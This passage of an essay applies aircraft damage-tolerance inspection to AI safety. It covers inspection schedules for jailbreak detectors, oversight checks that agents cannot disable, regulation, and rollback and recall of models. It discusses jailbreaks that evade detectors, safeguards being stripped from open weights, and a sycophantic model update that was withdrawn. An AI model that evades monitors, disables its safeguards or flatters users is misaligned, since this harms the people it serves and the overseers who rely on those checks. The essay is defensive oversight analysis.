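To fit in two inspections before then, the operator has to check the detector about every 20 days.

Each inspection needs recent attacks, because a frozen detector will give the same results on old ones, and it needs enough of them to detect a decline. By day 20, the miss rate would be about 0.59%. If the operator tests 2,000 current attacks and raises the alarm at eight or more misses, the inspection has about a 90% chance of catching the decline. If the miss rate were still 0.2%, this test would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. An inspection on day 40 would almost certainly catch the decline.

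A smaller service may not receive enough attacks to detect a decline reliably. With 20 jailbreak attempts a day, it would collect only 400 in the 20 days between inspections. If the detector hadn't declined, an alarm set at three misses would again go off about 5% of the time. But even if staff found and labelled every attempt, both inspections would fail to catch a real decline about 31% of the time. Part of the reason is that each inspection covers attempts from the previous 20 days, so the measured rate lags behind the current one. The service would have to get more attacks from elsewhere, for example by sharing data with similar services.

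The 41-day estimate also depends on how the miss rate grows and where it starts. If the odds of a miss grew by a constant factor each day, the miss rate would take about 130 days to reach 1%. The small early sample also allows an initial miss rate of 1% rather than 0.2%, in which case the detector was already at the limit on the first day. The operator should therefore update the schedule after each inspection instead of relying on the first curve.

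### When the decline is sudden

Some models work well for months and then suddenly get worse. Suppose the detector still misses 0.2% of attacks on day 20 and passes its inspection. The next day, somebody publishes a jailbreak that always gets past the detector, and soon 10% of attacks use it. The miss rate jumps to about 10%, and the next inspection isn't until day 40.

The inspection on day 20 was accurate, but it could not have given a warning. A damage-tolerance schedule depends on a gap between when damage becomes detectable and when it becomes dangerous. Here there is no gap, so even hourly inspections could not guarantee that the operator finds the problem before the miss rate passes 1%.

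More frequent checks would still reduce the harm. If sudden jumps happen at random times, the next inspection on a 20-day schedule comes an average of 10 days after a jump. With 20 attempts a day, two of which use the new jailbreak, about 20 of those attacks would succeed in that time. A daily check would usually find the problem within a day, after one or two successful attacks.

A large jump is also easier to detect than a slow decline. An operator who examined all 20 attempts each day would see at least one miss on about 4% of days at a miss rate of 0.2%, and on about 88% of days after the jump. It makes sense to combine small daily checks for sudden failures with larger periodic inspections for gradual ones.

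Aircraft designers also protect against sudden failure with fail-safe structures, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. But Lincoln says the loss of an F-4 fighter in 1973 showed the Air Force that a structure isn't fail-safe unless inspectors find the broken part before the next one fails.

For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend an independent check that the agent can't disable or alter. It covers tool calls, requests for credentials and messages to the outside world. The response becomes stronger as the risk increases, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a human, blocking the action or isolating the system. The check can prevent harm even before the operator knows that the model has a new weakness. But the operator should record each time the check stops something, because a rise in interventions may be the first sign that the model's own safeguards have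 failed.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act relies on maintenance and monitoring rather than a fixed life. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Neither article sets a maximum age or a standard inspection interval.

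The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. It explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. Those standards will matter because a provider can't tell from a phrase such as "appropriate level" whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable.

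The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that looks for tumours on X-rays, and to release the new version only if it detects at least as many tumours as the old one without raising more false alarms.

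This is more efficient than repeating the approval process after every update. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer expects, and its tests may not measure every effect. A plan for GPT-4o that didn't measure sycophancy could have allowed the update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, is more general. It gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, from setting objectives to examining the resulting evidence. This flexibility is useful because AI systems vary so much, but two organizations could follow the framework and choose very different tests.

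*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), another NIST report, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release. Requiring operators to inspect a model therefore doesn't settle how they should do it.

### Safety evidence with an expiry date

Pan and colleagues propose a "reliability case", which is closer to a limit of validity. It is a written argument that sets out a system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests and monitoring. It also states when to renew the evidence, such as after a change to the model, its documents or its tools.

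Their worked example for self-driving cars is less specific about renewal. Its entry for limits and renewal warns, for instance, against combining collisions with disengagements, but gives no date, mileage or event after which the evidence expires. A useful reliability case would need to state such conditions. For a customer-service assistant, they might look like this, with invented limits:

| What the evidence covers | When it expires |
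|---|---|
| One combination of weights, instructions, classifiers and tools | Any of them changes |
| Conversations of up to 20 replies | The operator allows longer ones |
| Adults asking about orders | The operator adds another group or purpose |
| Recent jailbreaks | An inspection is more than 20 days overdue, or finds eight or more misses in 2,000 |

The condition about purpose is easy to overlook. The Air Force designed the B-47 to bomb from high altitude, but in late 1957 it began using the aircraft extensively at low altitude, where turbulence and steep manoeuvres put much more stress on the wings. The fatigue failures followed within months. Lincoln describes a similar problem with the T-38 trainer. Its users changed how they flew it without telling the maintenance engineers, who therefore didn't adjust the inspection intervals. A company that moves an assistant from answering questions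 about orders to giving medical advice may likewise leave its old inspection schedule in place.

An expiry condition also needs a consequence. An airline has to stop flying an aircraft that reaches its limit of validity. An AI operator could retest the affected parts of the system, or disable a feature until it has new evidence. Noting that the evidence is out of date but continuing as before would make the condition pointless.

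Systems that change themselves need yet another schedule. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each self-update that the system keeps as a repair, which means recording the version, testing it independently, and comparing failures before and after. They also recommend that a human confirm important changes. If a system updated itself every day, an inspection every 20 days would leave up to 19 intermediate versions untested.

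### Rollback, retirement and recall

Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can undo a harmful change, but it doesn't help against a new jailbreak if the earlier version has the same weakness. The operator then has to add a safeguard, retrain the model or withdraw the feature that attackers are exploiting. Adding a safeguard or retraining creates a new configuration that needs testing, so operators should keep a tested fallback ready.

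If no repair works, the operator of a hosted model can shut it down. After the Comet crash near Naples, the authorities grounded all Comets by withdrawing their airworthiness certificate. The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

A developer can't recall open weights, though it can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask websites to remove the old file. Someone who wants to misuse the model has good reason to keep the old version, which has weaker safeguards.

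Inspection can still work for companies that host open-weight models, since they control their own services. They can check for new attacks, update their classifiers and replace the model. The developer can help by publishing a limit of validity with the weights, so someone who downloads the model in 2030 knows its safety tests covered only attacks known in 2026. None of this protects against a person who deliberately removes the safeguards.

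For open weights, the most cautious version of damage tolerance is therefore to assume before release that somebody will remove every safeguard. The developer then has to assess what harm the model could help that person do, and withhold the weights if that harm is unacceptable. This assessment can also go out of date, because people may later combine the model with better tools or training methods. If a later assessment finds more potential harm, the developer won't be able to act on it, as the operator of a hosted model could.

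A developer could reduce this uncertainty by offering the model as a hosted service for a year before publishing the weights. During that year, the developer would learn how people attack the model and could still withdraw it. It would learn less about what people could do by retraining the model themselves, so it would have to test that separately before publishing the weights.
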